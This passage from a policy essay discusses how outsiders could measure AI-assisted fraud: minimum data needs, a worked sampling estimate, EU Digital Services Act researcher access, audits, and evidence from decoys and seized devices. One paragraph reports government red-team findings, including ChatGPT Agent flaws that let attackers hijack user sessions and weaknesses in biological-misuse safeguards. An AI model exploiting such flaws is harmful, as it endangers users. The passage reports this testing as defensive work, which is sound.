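This is a bad precedent for measuring AI misuse, because tracking a trend requires repeating the same measurements over several years. A provider would also have the strongest reason to end access when the results became embarrassing. Voluntary studies by OpenAI and Anthropic are useful, but they can't replace a legal right to the data.

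### The minimum an outsider needs

To separate a rise in fraud from better detection, an outsider needs at least:

- the number of accounts banned for fraud each month, and how many separate operations they belonged to
- the number of active accounts
- a dated record of changes to classifiers, ban rules and the number of reviewers
- the results of an unchanged classifier for each period
- a random sample of activity that the provider did not flag, which reviewers judge by the same rules every year

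The last item is the hardest to provide. Fraud is so rare that a small random sample would contain almost none of it. Researchers can instead sample more heavily from accounts that the classifier nearly flagged, then correct for the oversampling.

| Invented sample | Accounts, about | Reviewed each year | Fraud found, first year | Fraud found, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 80 |
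| All other unflagged accounts | 990,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 2 |

The reviewers checked one in five of the nearly flagged accounts and one in 99 of the rest, so they multiply their findings by 5 and 99:

missed in the first year = 100 × 5 + 3 × 99 ≈ 800

missed in the second year = 80 × 5 + 2 × 99 ≈ 600

The provider banned 200 fraud accounts in the first year and 400 in the second. Its detection rate doubled from 20% to 40%, so there were about 1,000 fraud accounts in each year.

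The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the three accounts found in the larger group. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained one such account or six, which would put the first year's total at about 800 or 1,300. Researchers could probably detect a doubling of fraud but not a rise of 10%.

The sample would also intrude on users' privacy. Reviewers would examine 12,000 accounts a year, and about 99% of them would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. A model could do most of the reading, but people would have to check some of its judgements.

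Even a perfect answer would cover only this provider, so it would miss any fraudsters who had moved to a competitor. AI-assisted fraud could also rise without any increase in total fraud, if existing fraudsters had started using chatbots.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) requires them to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public security. A company that breaches the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

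The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data that researchers can request, including records of changes to content-moderation systems and archives of moderated content and accounts. These would cover an important part of the minimum list. A regulator can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment, without receiving a copy.

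Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT, at least in part, from January 2027 because ChatGPT has been designated a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Peers reported no later additions as of mid-October, so Anthropic's Claude apparently has no duties under Article 40.

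The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. A fraud researcher would mainly need the chats, since a fraudster can get ChatGPT to write a script without searching the web. The researcher would also have to persuade a regulator that such fraud is a systemic risk. Article 40(12), which covers publicly accessible data, would help little because most conversations are private.

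Access under Article 40(4) has been slow to produce results, even for social media. When access began in October 2025, the German regulator said in *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025) that it was well prepared to review applications. By May 19, 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Matheson (2026) still expected the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large platforms, to issue its first demand for data soon.

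Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a September talk that regulators had not yet approved any application for access, according to the notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, so Weller is more likely to be right.

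Approval is difficult to get, as Goanta and Iamnitchi found when their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator found that the application failed on five of seven points, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The team could not prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and now advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs lawyers and security staff from the start.

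Tech Policy Press calculated that the process can take up to 175 working days: 80 for the regulator's decision, 30 for the company's objections and 65 for mediation. A team that applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 might have to wait until September. By then, OpenAI would have deleted many of the conversations that existed when the team applied. A company can object that it doesn't have the requested data, and the regulator must judge whether that objection is justified. So researchers should probably ask for samples of future conversations.

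Companies may also dispute what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the DSA nor the Delegated Regulation defines "data", and that platforms interpret it narrowly as predefined, aggregated datasets. Under that interpretation, a researcher could get monthly ban totals but no sample of unflagged accounts.

Enforcement has worked better for public data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to its public posts until June 30, for research on the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and in July it approved the company's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The US government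 has announced that it will join the challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A legal right to data is stronger than a voluntary scheme, but political pressure could still weaken it.

### Auditors and officials inside the company

The DSA also requires yearly audits by outside firms, which the audited company pays for. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published results as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The authors' outlet built a tool that lets AI assistants search them. Auditors can examine records that nobody else outside the company sees, but the public again receives a report on questions that someone else chose.

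Government institutes have had unusually deep access to AI companies' safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US testing centre, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including non-public versions, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These tests showed how protections could fail, but didn't measure how many real users had got past them.

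The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. In the fraud example, the evaluators could check that the sample was random, and that the company had not started counting each of a gang's 30 accounts separately in the second year. They could also ask employees why they closed a case. But like the two other frontier AI bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act mainly concerns dangerous models, so evaluators might not get access to records of users' misuse unless the final law specifically provided for it.

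### Objections to outside access

Removing names from conversations doesn't reliably make them anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations are often more revealing than searches. The risk of identification is a strong argument against publishing them, but a weaker one against letting researchers study them in a secure environment where they can't copy the text and staff check results before release.

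Offenders could learn which tricks work by reading a published study. Researchers could avoid most of this risk by publishing detection rates for broad categories and leaving out the classifier's weak points. But the DSA requires vetted researchers to make their results public, and Goanta and Iamnitchi doubt that ordinary academic publication suits the most sensitive data. Delaying publication by several months would help, as would a confidential annex for the regulator.

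Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a classifier is expensive to build and a competitor could learn from its design. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions of access but don't automatically justify a refusal. This seems like a reasonable compromise for fraud research, because estimating a detection rate doesn't require the classifier's code.

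The risk of state surveillance is harder to address. An official who can search for scam scripts can also search for criticism of the government, and a company that gives one country's officials access will find it harder to refuse another's. A law could bar officials from searching for named people and keep police out of the system, but those limits would work only if courts enforced them. It would be safer to give the work to a statistics agency or to universities, and let them export only totals.

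Access can also make researchers dependent on the company that grants it. Meta worked with academics on a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's news feed during the study, which may have made its usual algorithm look better at limiting misinformation. A dated record of changes to the feed would have made this one easier to spot.

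Regulators can reduce this dependence by choosing the researchers themselves, as they do under Article 40. However, vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation (European Commission, 2025) and be independent of commercial interests. Security companies such as Talos, which have some of the most relevant experience, would therefore probably not qualify.

### Evidence that public bodies could collect themselves

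Governments and universities can get some of their evidence from sources other than AI companies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* urges governments to collect their own evidence from incidents and suggests that bodies such as CISA and the US defence research agency DARPA fund better forensic methods. If that evidence showed that one model had greatly helped many attackers, a government could require stronger safeguards for that model.

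Public bodies could run decoys like the unprotected AI servers that Zenity Labs set up, and publish the results every year. The public bodies would own the records, so no company could withdraw them. But a decoy has to give useful answers to keep an attacker's trust, so a government would have to decide how much it was willing to help criminals. A decoy for fraud could be simpler, such as email addresses and telephone numbers belonging to invented pensioners. It would record how scammers' methods changed, though usually not which model they used.

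For the fraud question, the most useful public source may be computers and phones that police have already seized. Suppose police examine 200 devices from fraud cases each year and find prompts or other signs of AI use on 60 in the first year and 90 in the second. The share would rise from 30% to 45%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. Changes in a provider's classifiers wouldn't directly affect the result, and police could also find evidence of self-hosted models on the devices.

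The devices police seize come mostly from careless fraudsters. Police may also get better at recognising AI use, so the share of devices with signs of it could rise even if use did not. They could limit this second problem by keeping copies of the data from the first year's devices, where the law allows it, and examining them again with the second year's methods. A national crime survey, which asks a random sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, could show whether fraud itself had risen. If the survey found no change in fraud while the share of seized devices with signs of AI use rose by half, the most likely explanation would be that existing fraudsters had adopted AI.
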